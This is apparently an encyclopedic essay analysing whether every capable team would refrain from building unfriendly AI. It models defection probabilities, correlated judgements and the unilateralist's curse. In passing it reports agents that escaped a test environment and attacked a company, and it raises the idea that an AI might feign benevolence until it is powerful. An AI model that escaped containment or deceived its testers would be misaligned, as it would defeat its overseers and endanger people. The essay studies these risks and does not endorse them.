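# Would every team able to build unfriendly AI refrain, and could a single team that did not cause a catastrophe?

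## What exactly is the argument?

Companies and governments in several countries are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Some researchers fear that such a system could slip out of human control and cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. A common reassurance is that, although the danger is real, anyone skilled enough to build such a system will be skilled enough to foresee what it would do, and will choose not to build it. The usual reply is that this expects too much of too many people, because even if nearly every team able to build a dangerous AI refrained, a single team that did not might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

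### Terms

An *unfriendly AI* is an AI powerful enough to endanger humanity whose goals do not include human welfare, whether or not its makers intended that. The term comes from "Friendly AI", coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) use "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it improves itself. An unfriendly AI need not be hostile to endanger people. People live on scarce resources, and an AI that found a use for the same energy that better served its own goals would make human survival unlikely.

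An unfriendly AI also doesn't have to outthink people at everything. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that an AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. Many AIs, however, are neither friendly nor unfriendly. The reference entry *friendly artificial intelligence* mentions "oracles", hypothetical systems that do not push strongly towards any outcome, good or bad, or do so only because of how their operators use them.

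A *capable team* is a company, state project or smaller organisation with the knowledge, staff and computing power to build an unfriendly AI. To *refrain* is to choose not to build or run one despite being able to, so a laboratory that could not have built one does not count as an example of restraint.

A *rogue team* is a capable team that goes ahead while the others refrain. It can do so in very different states of mind:

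- A malicious team wants the harm, or wants a weapon that will do it.
- A reckless team knows that the danger is serious and accepts it for the sake of money, glory or an advantage over a rival.
- A mistaken team believes that its AI is friendly, or too weak to hurt anyone, and is wrong.

The argument requires only one of these to happen, once. Mistaken teams are especially difficult to deal with because a mistaken team would sincerely tell an inspector that it is refraining. It doesn't intend to build an unfriendly AI and doesn't think it has built one. Even if every team in the world promised never to build one, this team would not change its plans.

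Finally, an AI or a team is *decisive* if it is sufficient by itself to cause a global catastrophe, whatever the other teams do.

### The four premises

People tend to state the argument in a sentence and skip the steps. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained of this in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, his critique of the institute where Yudkowsky worked. He wrote that he had found no clear logical argument laid out anywhere and had to construct one himself before he could reject it. His reconstruction starts with "someone" building an advanced AI without a provably friendly design, and it includes a fast takeoff, a quick jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

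A version that does not build in the fast takeoff has four premises:

1. Several teams become capable of building an unfriendly AI.
2. Not all of them refrain.
3. One team that goes ahead is enough, because the AI it builds is decisive.
4. Nobody stops that team in time.

If all four premises hold, a catastrophe follows. The speed of takeoff is now a reason to believe the last two, that one team is enough and that nobody will stop it, and someone who doubts a fast takeoff can still look for other reasons. These two premises are easy to confuse. The first of them is about what an unfriendly AI could do once it was running at full strength, while the second is about the period before then, when inspectors might find the project or a government might cut its power supply.

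Some people use the argument to conclude only that nobody should rely on voluntary restraint, not that a catastrophe is coming. This weaker conclusion is easier to defend because the premises only have to be likely enough to worry about. It also answers the claim that we needn't worry because builders will be sensible.

Grant for a moment that one team is enough and that nobody will stop it. Write $R_i$ for "team $i$ refrains". Safety through restraint then requires

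$$R_1 \text{ and } R_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } R_n,$$

while catastrophe requires only that $R_i$ be false for some $i$. The first is a claim about all the teams and the second is a claim about one. Evidence bears on them very unevenly. Suppose that there are ten capable teams and that nine have closed their projects, in public, with outsiders watching. An observer has learned a great deal about those nine and still does not know whether the world is safe. Had the observer learned only that the tenth was going ahead, that would have settled the matter.

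The imbalance grows over time. Going ahead requires only one team to do it once, but refraining requires every capable team to hold back year after year, perhaps under a new director with less money. Teams that become capable later have to refrain too.

Safety requires every team to refrain only because of the premise that one team is enough to cause a catastrophe. If it took five teams acting together, safety could survive four defectors. Even when safety does depend on every team, it isn't necessarily improbable. If only three teams are able to build unfriendly AI and they watch each other closely, all three may well refrain. The argument's logical form shows where safety could fail, but the likelihood of failure depends on how many teams there are and how they behave.

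The argument carries a similar burden itself, since it needs all four premises and a critic has to knock out only one.

### Everyone, a majority or one group

The distinction between needing everyone and needing only most people goes back at least to Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) reported that he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

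Yudkowsky sorts proposals for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. Unanimous strategies need everyone, because one person or small group that defects could ruin everything. Majority strategies need most of a group, such as a parliament, a country's voters, or the states in the United Nations. Local strategies need one group to gather enough will, talent and money to do a particular job. Yudkowsky considers unanimous strategies unworkable, though people still propose them. He thinks majority strategies sometimes work, given decades of effort and some luck. He finds local strategies usually the most plausible, since raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

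Universal restraint falls in the unanimous class. Yudkowsky makes this connection himself in discussing technology in general, where he argues that one group can speed up a technology it likes, slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and stopping one altogether tends to take everyone.

He also states when a majority would do. It would suffice under two assumptions:

- A majority of friendly AIs can effectively protect people against a minority of unfriendly ones.
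- The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself.

The situation would then resemble the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and those who did not could do damage, but not on a global scale. Ordinary laws would be useful, such as ones requiring researchers to publish their safety plans or penalising those whose AIs did harm. Some mistakes would still happen, but that might be tolerable as long as most AIs were friendly.

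The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a single defector can do worldwide damage. Yudkowsky treats the answer as a fact of nature that human decisions cannot change. That seems too strong, because the harm an AI can do must depend partly on how much computing power it can get and how well people have protected their networks and laboratories, and people make decisions that affect both. His claim is more plausible if he means only that nobody can make a single AI harmless just by wanting it to be.

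In the chapter, Yudkowsky hoped for a very difficult local strategy rather than universal restraint. One group would build a friendly AI at the first attempt, before anyone else built one to a lower standard, and that AI would then prevent unfriendly ones or find some other way to keep people safe. He also described a world in which only unanimous restraint could save humanity, because one AI could destroy it despite the efforts of friendly ones, and no AI would be strong enough to keep researchers from building more. He thought humanity would be doomed in that world, since repeated attempts would eventually produce a destructive AI, but he considered the scenario unlikely.

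This avoids the conclusion by denying the fourth premise, since a friendly AI would do the stopping. But a group that tries this must build an extremely powerful AI, and if it has misjudged its own design, it is itself the mistaken team.

### One builder

Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that if someone discovers a recipe for a rogue AI and it becomes generally accessible, a single person bent on genocide, or a handful of them, could cause the catastrophe by following it. (He uses "rogue" for the AI, whereas a rogue team in the sense above is a group of people.) He says people with that sort of hatred have always existed, but have been limited because they are fairly rare and generally lack the means to harm humanity as a whole. An accessible recipe would give them the means. He contrasts this with the nuclear bomb, which takes huge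 capital and expertise and destroys one city or region at a time.

Much of the argument depends on the word "accessible". When Bengio wrote, training a leading language model took a cluster of about 10,000 specialised chips drawing, by his estimate, on the order of a million watts, which is more than a lone individual could assemble. He worries that if hardware keeps getting cheaper and open-source developers keep publishing trained models, a person with bad intentions could start from somebody else's model and supply only the instructions. He adds that no AI of the time was powerful enough to carry out genocidal instructions. The conditional therefore establishes little about the present, and it leaves open how long only a few people would know how to build such an AI.

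Yudkowsky and Nate Soares summarized the argument in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is a stronger claim than the four premises. "Anyone" makes no exception for a careful builder who gets friendliness right, so on this view the good intentions of the first team to succeed offer no protection. A reader can reject that claim and still accept the argument, which requires only one unfriendly AI and is compatible with any number of friendly ones.

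### Going ahead without ill will

Yudkowsky has put little weight on genocidal builders, who make the argument vivid but also make it seem to depend on a rare kind of person. In the 2006 draft, he writes that few people would press a button they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe, and that the alarming case is someone who feels confident the button does something else. In a companion chapter, quoted in the post *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, he points out that even reckless scientists and faceless corporations need the world to survive if they are to get their tenure and profits. He infers that if anyone destroys the Earth, it will probably be by mistake.

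Critch and Krueger provide a more systematic list. They are concerned with "misaligned prepotent AI", where *prepotent* means, roughly, able to transform the world as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. They name five ways in which such a system could come into use:

- *Uncoordinated development*: developers produce it without coordinating their work with one another.
- *Unrecognised prepotence*: the developers do not realise how powerful it is.
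- *Unrecognised misalignment*: they do not realise that its goals are wrong.
- *Involuntary deployment*: it gets into the world although its developers did not choose to release it.
- *Voluntary deployment*: someone releases it on purpose.

Voluntary deployment is the only type with an obvious role for malice, and it covers reckless teams just as well. The two unrecognised types correspond to the two parts of the definition of unfriendly AI, since a team can be wrong about its system's power or its goals. Errors about goals may be harder to catch. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because people would destroy it if it revealed itself earlier. If so, a team could test its system honestly and still be falsely reassured.

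Teams would have to refrain from building the AI as well as from running it, because deployment can be involuntary. A team might build the AI, become afraid of it and lock it away, and then have it stolen. Uncoordinated development is a stranger case, because there may be no single rogue team.

Four of the five routes need no ill will, so they would remain open even in a world with no genocidal people. This count doesn't show how often each type of route would occur, and Critch and Krueger say they are not predicting that any of their scenarios will happen.

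Pressure from rivals makes teams less likely to refrain, even if they want nothing worse than to win. Bengio mentions armed forces that want AI agents for cyberwar, and companies competing for market share, which may find that a system performs better when they give it more autonomy. Even without rivalry, when several well-meaning teams each decide for themselves whether to build, the most optimistic team determines the outcome for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

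### The main replies

Critics dispute each premise. They argue that few teams are capable, because staff and computing power cost so much, and that a handful of teams might all refrain where hundreds would not. The teams also share evidence, so a warning clear enough to stop one would probably stop the rest. Other AIs or ordinary defences can contain a single unfriendly AI, in which case no team could cause a catastrophe alone. Governments or rival teams can also stop a defector if they find its project before it is finished.

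## How does the chance that someone goes ahead grow with the number of teams?

Restraint works only if every team able to build unfriendly AI refrains, so each new capable team adds another way for it to fail. How quickly the danger grows depends on how likely each team is to go ahead and how closely the teams' decisions are linked.

### The basic calculation

Let $p$ be the chance that a given capable team goes ahead, whether from malice, recklessness or error. The team refrains with probability $1-p$. Suppose there are $n$ teams with the same $p$, and that they decide independently, meaning that knowing what one team did would not help anyone predict what another will do. The chance that all of them refrain is then $(1-p)^n$, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

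$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each team is 95% likely to refrain, $p$ is 0.05. With ten teams, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 40%, and with a hundred it is 99.4%. The table gives this chance for other values.

| Chance that each team goes ahead | 3 teams | 10 teams | 30 teams | 100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% |

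The first few teams add the most risk. At $p = 0.05$, the second team adds almost five percentage points and the hundredth adds about 0.03 points. Holding the number of capable teams at three rather than ten would therefore lower the risk a lot, while holding it at ninety rather than a hundred would barely change it.

A team that holds back this year can change its mind next year, so repeated decisions raise the risk just as extra teams do. If each team decides afresh every year, with chance $p$ of going ahead each time, ten teams make a hundred decisions in ten years. The chance that at least one team goes ahead in that time is 99.4% if $p$ is 5%, and about 39% if $p$ is 0.5%.

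Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the yearly version of the formula to estimate how long a civilization would last if many people could each end it. $E$ is the number of people or groups with the means to do so, and $P$ is the chance per year that each of them does, for any reason, including hatred, mental illness, ineptitude and equipment that isn't fail-safe. The median survival time is about $0.7/(E \times P)$ years. If $E$ grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

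*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts numbers into this model. About 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilization, civilization's median survival time would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 people or groups, it would be 251 years. Both inputs are guesses, since nobody has measured the one-in-a-million chance, and someone with five papers on genetic techniques may be far from able to make such a plague. But the example shows that a tiny risk per person can add up to a large total risk when there are many people.

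### When one team is worse than the rest

Teams will not all have the same $p$. Suppose that nine teams are certain to refrain and the tenth has a 50% chance of going ahead. The average $p$ is still 0.05, but the chance that at least one team goes ahead is 50%, compared with 40% if all ten have a $p$ of 0.05. If twenty teams each have a $p$ of 0.05, the chance is 64%. If nineteen of them are certain to refrain and one is certain to go ahead, the average is the same but the chance is 100%.

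If teams act independently and their average probability of going ahead is fixed, the chance that at least one goes ahead is higher when some teams are more likely to do so than others. Sotos describes the limiting case, a person who acquires the technology in order to end civilization. That person has a $P$ of 1, so the caution of everyone else makes no difference.

The average team's chance of going ahead is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Training and persuasion aimed at the whole field could lower that average without changing the team most likely to go ahead. If nine of ten teams are certain to refrain, all of the risk comes from the tenth, and further work on the other nine does not reduce it.

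The chance also depends on how likely each team is to go ahead. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, almost every citizen has access to many weapons able to destroy the world, but all of them are pacifists. In the other, there is only one such weapon and only a quarter of the population can reach it, but the citizens are psychopaths. Torres argues that the second world is more dangerous. In the formula, a low enough $p$ can make up for a very large $n$, but $p$ has to be low for everyone.

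### Teams that judge alike

The strongest mathematical objection to these figures is that real teams do not decide independently. They hire from the same universities, read the same papers and watch each other's accidents.

Suppose that the evidence of danger will turn out to be either overwhelming or ambiguous, with equal probability. If it is overwhelming, all ten teams refrain. If it is ambiguous, each team has a 10% chance of going ahead. The average $p$ is still 0.05, but the chance that somebody goes ahead is now

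$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\left(1-0.9^{10}\right)\approx 0.33,$$

or 33% instead of 40%. The reduction is modest for ten teams and very large for a hundred, where the chance falls from 99.4% to 50%. Adding more teams after that hardly raises it, because half the time the evidence stops them all.

This is because defections now tend to happen together. If one team is enough to cause a catastrophe, a second or third defector in the same scenario makes no difference, so for the same average number of defectors, a catastrophe is less likely when defections cluster.

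If all the teams always make the same choice, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 5%, however many teams there are. If no two teams ever go ahead together, perhaps because each would do so only if the others held back, the chances for ten teams add up to 50%. So if we know only that each of ten teams has a 5% chance of going ahead, the overall risk could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The 40% figure assumes that the teams choose independently.

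Sotos says his survival times are a best case because any spread around the average value of $P$ would shorten them. This is true when individuals differ around a fixed average, but not when the uncertainty is about a value they all share, as the example of the overwhelming evidence shows.

The same reasoning applies to a single team over time. A team that has held back for ten years is probably a cautious one, so it is less likely to go ahead in its eleventh year than it seemed in its first. If a team is equally likely to be one that never goes ahead and one that has a 10% chance each year, the risk over ten years is 33%, compared with 40% for a team with a constant 5% chance each year. A new director or owner would partly reverse this drop in risk, since the team's record would be weaker evidence of what it will do next.

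Several things could lead teams to similar judgements. They may see the same evidence, if researchers publish what they find. A profession can develop norms, so that an engineer who proposed a forbidden project would expect the same reaction in any laboratory. Teams can also all learn of a visible accident at once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that by the middle of September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both spoken in favour of slowing the pace of development. These rivals moved in the same direction, although the accident may not have been the only cause, and favouring a slower pace is much less than refraining.

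This is a good reason to reject the figure of 99.4%, but less of a reason to feel safe, because sharing evidence does not by itself lower any team's $p$. Teams that all rely on the same faulty safety test will all make the same mistake.

The link also has to include every team. Suppose nine teams always decide as one, with a 5% chance of going ahead, while the tenth works in secret, ignores the profession's norms and has its own separate 5% chance. The overall risk is almost 10%, the same as for two independent teams. The formula should therefore use something like the number of *separate* judgements, and a secret project raises that number by one.

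### Vetoes inside a team

So far each team has counted as a single decision-maker, but a large project involves many people, some of whom may refuse to take part. If each of them can stop the project, a larger team is safer because it is more likely to include someone who will.

Suppose a project needs twenty key people, each with a real veto and a 20% chance of refusing. The project goes ahead only if all twenty agree, and the chance of that is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. With ten independent teams like this, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 11%, and with a hundred it is 69%. Vetoes make each team far less likely to go ahead than a typical member deciding alone, but with enough teams it is still likely that at least one will.

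The best reason for thinking that $p$ is low may be that a deranged or reckless individual can't build a frontier AI alone if the work takes dozens of skilled colleagues who would notice what was happening. But this reasoning depends on the colleagues being a fair sample of people with the skills, on their being irreplaceable, and on the project needing so many of them.

People who would refuse tend never to join such a project, or they leave it. If the twenty who remain each have a 2% chance of refusing, there is a 67% chance that none of them refuses and the project goes ahead. There are signs of this sorting at the leading AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of recklessly racing to build systems they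 cannot fully control. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, shares much of the worry and puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, but he remains there. Coxon's resignation removed an objector from the company without blocking its work.

A person can believe that AI is very dangerous and still think that staying at a company that develops it is the responsible choice. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought that AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through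 its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how many employees see staying as responsible.

Staff are also replaceable. Suppose thirty people have the necessary skills, each still has a 20% chance of refusing, and the project needs any twenty of them. It can now find enough willing people about 97% of the time. The individuals are no less scrupulous than before, but when one refuses, the recruiter can ask someone else.

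Refusals inside a team can be linked too. If all twenty people always decide alike because they share an outlook, the project goes ahead 80% of the time, since the team effectively has one veto instead of twenty. Agreement within a team therefore makes that team more likely to go ahead, unlike agreement between teams, which lowers the chance that any team does.

Automated research would reduce the number of people who must agree to the project. If three people could run it with AI systems doing the rest, it would go ahead 51% of the time. Researchers disagree about how near this is. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers about systems that help create better versions of themselves with little human involvement. About 26% said such systems already existed, 21% expected them within two years and 35% thought they would take three to 25 years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii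 avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

The AI systems might refuse to help. But a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so they provide roughly one veto, and a determined team could retrain the model or use another. Different models may not judge independently either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about the risk of extinction. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the answers probably amount to far fewer than 241 independent judgements. The experiment measured stated beliefs, not whether any of the models would refuse dangerous work.

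### People who would go ahead knowingly

Yudkowsky's best-known remark on this subject is his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. It is a play on the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. His serious point is that cheaper computing power lowers the skill needed to build an AI without making it any easier to build a friendly one.

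Taken literally, the law would make the number of capable people grow very fast. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 740 scores above 145 and about one in 44 above 130. The required IQ would take 22.5 years to fall from 145 to 130, and the number of qualified people would grow about seventeenfold. Yudkowsky offers no data for the rate, and a builder needs more than intelligence as long as training a leading model takes so much hardware. The law is also about $n$ rather than $p$. It gives a reason to expect more capable people, one of whom might eventually want a catastrophe.

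Torres uses the term "agential risk" for the danger from people who want to cause a catastrophe or who cause one by accident. Most terrorists are unlikely to want one, because their aims require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and the Islamic State could not rule a Middle East without inhabitants. Torres says much the same of most states.

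The people Torres worries about are rarer. Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved, and some future ecoterrorists might think human extinction necessary to save the biosphere. Some mass killers simply want to kill as many people as possible before they die. Torres adds negative utilitarians, who hold that the ultimate aim of morality is to minimise suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this view seems to recommend destroying humanity, since nobody would then be left to suffer. But a person can hold some version of the view without wanting to act on that conclusion.

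Not everyone who wants a catastrophe wants extinction. Torres's later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes that aim from killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization and starting an apocalyptic war. People's aims affect which weapon they would choose. Torres mentions the bomber Ted Kaczynski, who wanted civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to die out, so he might have avoided a weapon likely to kill everyone. An uncontrollable AI would seem a bad choice for him for the same reason.

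This literature helps rule people out, but it doesn't show how many people remain, how many of them could ever join a capable team, or whether their colleagues would notice. Multiplying the small share of people who have the motive by the small share who have the skill gives a very small number, but nobody knows how small, and one such person with access to an easy enough method might be enough.

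Some AI researchers have no wish to harm anyone but would accept a future in which AI takes over from humanity. Richard Sutton, who invented many of the techniques of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it for results), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is "inevitable". He gave four reasons:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view on how the world should be run.
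- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human level.
- The most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

The first of these is close to the case against relying on universal restraint, since it implies that nobody can make everyone hold back. Sutton draws a much more cheerful conclusion. He thinks people should be proud of bringing about a great transition in the universe, and says they can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or be horrified by them.

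Sutton told Patel that some of the possible outcomes are bad, that people should try to make the future good, and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, so he is not asking for human extinction. Still, someone who sees succession as an achievement has one less reason to refrain than someone who sees it as the end of everything worthwhile. Sutton's interview shows that an eminent researcher can express the first view openly. It would take a different kind of study to find out how many others agree, and whether they would act differently from their colleagues when faced with evidence of danger.

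### What the surveys measure

The largest body of evidence on researchers' attitudes comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed them four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked how likely they thought future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people.

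AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in total, 51% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

Only about a tenth of those invited replied. In the journal account of the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, which somewhat eases the concern about bias in who took part. But AI Impacts drew its 2024 sample from people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and employees of the frontier companies publish there less and less. The survey therefore probably under-represents the people whose decisions matter most.

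Statements from those companies' current and former employees cannot fill the gap, because those who speak up are self-selected and answer different questions. Klainerman (2026) lists some of their estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Self-selection can change such figures a lot. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median.

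Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure $p$, the chance that a team would go ahead. The researchers were estimating the chance of a bad outcome, and their estimates are a poor guide to what they would do. Nanda gives a high estimate but works at a leading laboratory. Somebody who answers "zero" may be more likely to go ahead than he is, because that person sees no reason to hold back.

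Treating the median of 10% as $p$ would also count the same risk twice. A researcher estimating the chance of extinction has to consider how many teams there will be, whether any of them will go ahead and whether someone will stop them. The estimate already includes a guess at the formula's result, so it cannot also be an input to the formula.

For a 90% chance that nobody goes ahead, each team's chance of going ahead, $p$, would have to be about 1% with ten independent teams and about 0.1% with a hundred. If the ten teams had to hold back for ten years, $p$ would have to be about 0.1% per year. Nobody can tell from present surveys and interviews whether the true figure is 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

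Malice may account for very little of the risk. Torres thinks accidents could be an even greater threat than terrorism if dangerous technologies become widely accessible, and imagines 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 99%. Even if ten teams had no hostile or reckless members, each would need about a 99% chance of judging its own AI correctly for the ten together to have a 90% chance of safety.

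## Why would a team that means well go ahead?

When well-meaning teams decide separately whether to go ahead, the decision is left to the most optimistic of them, an effect called the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) worked out how strong the effect can be and what might counter it.

In the situation they describe, all the agents want the common good. Each makes its own estimate, with some random error, of what a project would contribute to it, and any one of them can carry out the project whether or not the others agree. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done this before him. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting, but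 their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The idea comes from auction theory. If bidders estimate an item's value independently, the bidder with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. An auction winner who overpays bears the loss personally, but Austin's mistake harmed a whole country.

### The curse in numbers

Let $V$ be the true value of a project, with zero meaning that the world would be neither better nor worse for it. Each agent's estimate is $V$ plus an error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an error is smaller than $x$. If $V$ is negative, one agent wrongly acts with probability $1-F(-V)$, and the chance that at least one of $N$ independent agents does so is

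$$1-F(-V)^N.$$

This is the formula for at least one defector, with the chance of an honest misjudgement in place of $p$.

Suppose that the true value of an action is −1 and that agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An agent acts wrongly if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is almost exactly 50% with four agents, 58% with five, and 82% with ten.

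These agents guess too low as often as too high, so the average of their ten estimates would usually be close to the true value of −1. But whether the project goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which is on average about 1.5 too high, enough to make a harmful project look good. Adding more agents makes the average more accurate but pushes the highest estimate further above the truth.

Mistakes in the other direction matter much less. If the true value is +1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly holding back, but the project is lost only if all of them hold back. With five agents, the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

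The curse is weak when a project is very bad compared with the typical error in estimates of its value. With a true value of −3, at least one of ten agents goes ahead only 1.3% of the time. But for AI, the typical error grows with the stakes, so the danger does not guarantee that well-meaning teams would never build something that could kill everyone. Teams agree that extinction would be bad but disagree about how likely it is. If one team puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 10%, the gap between their estimates of the project's value widens in proportion to what is at stake. Clearer evidence would narrow that gap.

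An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) includes a short proof that the chance of a wrong action rises towards 100% as agents are added, unless errors are limited in size and the project is so bad that even the largest error could not make it look good. The chance rises more slowly if the agents tend to be pessimistic. In a small group, the curse might even usefully offset that pessimism, though Bostrom and his co-authors think this is rare.

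The model fits AI imperfectly because Bostrom and colleagues assume that the project has the same value whoever carries it out, but different teams would build different AIs. A team might agree that building advanced AI is generally a bad idea and still consider its own design an exception. It could then misjudge its own design as well as the technology in general.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the curse's name in a second sense, for a model in which the actors most worried about catastrophe race fastest because they trust their rivals' safety work less than their own. In the original model, the least worried agent goes ahead, and rivalry plays no part. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the original sense when it suggests that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome of AI development.

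### Remedies and what they require

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. People acting for the common good who could each act alone should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three models for following the principle. In the collective deliberation model, people share what they know. In the meta-rationality model, each person privately corrects their own estimate. In the moral deference model, people keep their opinions but defer to somebody else's decision or the group's.

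The table shows how several rules work for five agents with the same errors as before. Following the principle perfectly would stop the harmful project and allow the beneficial one.

| Rule for five agents | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
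| One named agent decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All pool their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% |
| Any agent can block the project | under 0.1% | 42% |

Pooling works best because independent errors largely cancel out. It also requires the most from secretive teams, which would have to identify one another, communicate and report honestly. Sharing information can itself be dangerous, since a team may be unable to explain why a design is dangerous without explaining the design. Competition makes pooling harder, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy. People may also still disagree after sharing everything they know.

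An agent can raise its threshold for going ahead without talking to anyone. Its decision to go ahead makes a difference only if everyone else has decided not to, so it should ask what the project is worth given that all the others considered it and declined. Their refusals are evidence that the agent has overestimated the project. Sensible bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

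Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for acting, assuming that the true values of projects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. If there are two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, only on an estimate above 1. The 2013 version adds a case in which the only evidence is a green or red light, and green is right 75% of the time. Several agents who cannot communicate do better if each acts on only some of the green lights, and on a smaller share of them as the group grows.

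This remedy suits secretive teams better than the others, but each agent still has to estimate how many others there are. If there are ten teams but each believes it has only one competitor, all of them set their threshold at 0.54, and the harmful project goes ahead 47% of the time. The agents also need to use the same rule. If four of five agents set their threshold at 1 and the fifth acts on any positive estimate, the harmful project goes ahead 23% of the time, roughly twice as often as when all five set it at 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually do the calculation, since the value of a real project is seldom known as a number.

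Deference is simpler, and their slogan for it is "comply in action, defy in thought". They illustrate it with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person able to carry out the project may decide whether to do it. The group then faces one person's 16% chance of error instead of five separate chances. Nobody would accept the rule, but it shows that even an arbitrary decision-maker can be better than letting everyone act freely.

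A more realistic version is to defer to existing laws and customs. This works within a country if its laws leave the decision to one body. Between countries the curse reappears, because the government with the most favorable view of the project is the most likely to allow it. AI teams work under several governments, so one permissive government would be enough for a project to go ahead.

Voting protects the group from a single wild estimate, since the result follows the middle opinion. But it only works if each team knows who the others are and abides by the result even if it thinks the result is mistaken. If a vote is impossible, a team can imagine one and go ahead only if it expects that most of the others would approve. This helps even when teams overestimate how many others agree with them, as long as the most optimistic teams know that they are unusually optimistic. They may not find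 that out if everyone in the field works in secret.

Deciding who should vote is also a problem. If only capable teams vote, millions of people who would live with the consequences have no say. A team that votes but intends to go ahead whatever the result would also influence the other teams without accepting the same restriction. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open.

### Would competent builders know better?

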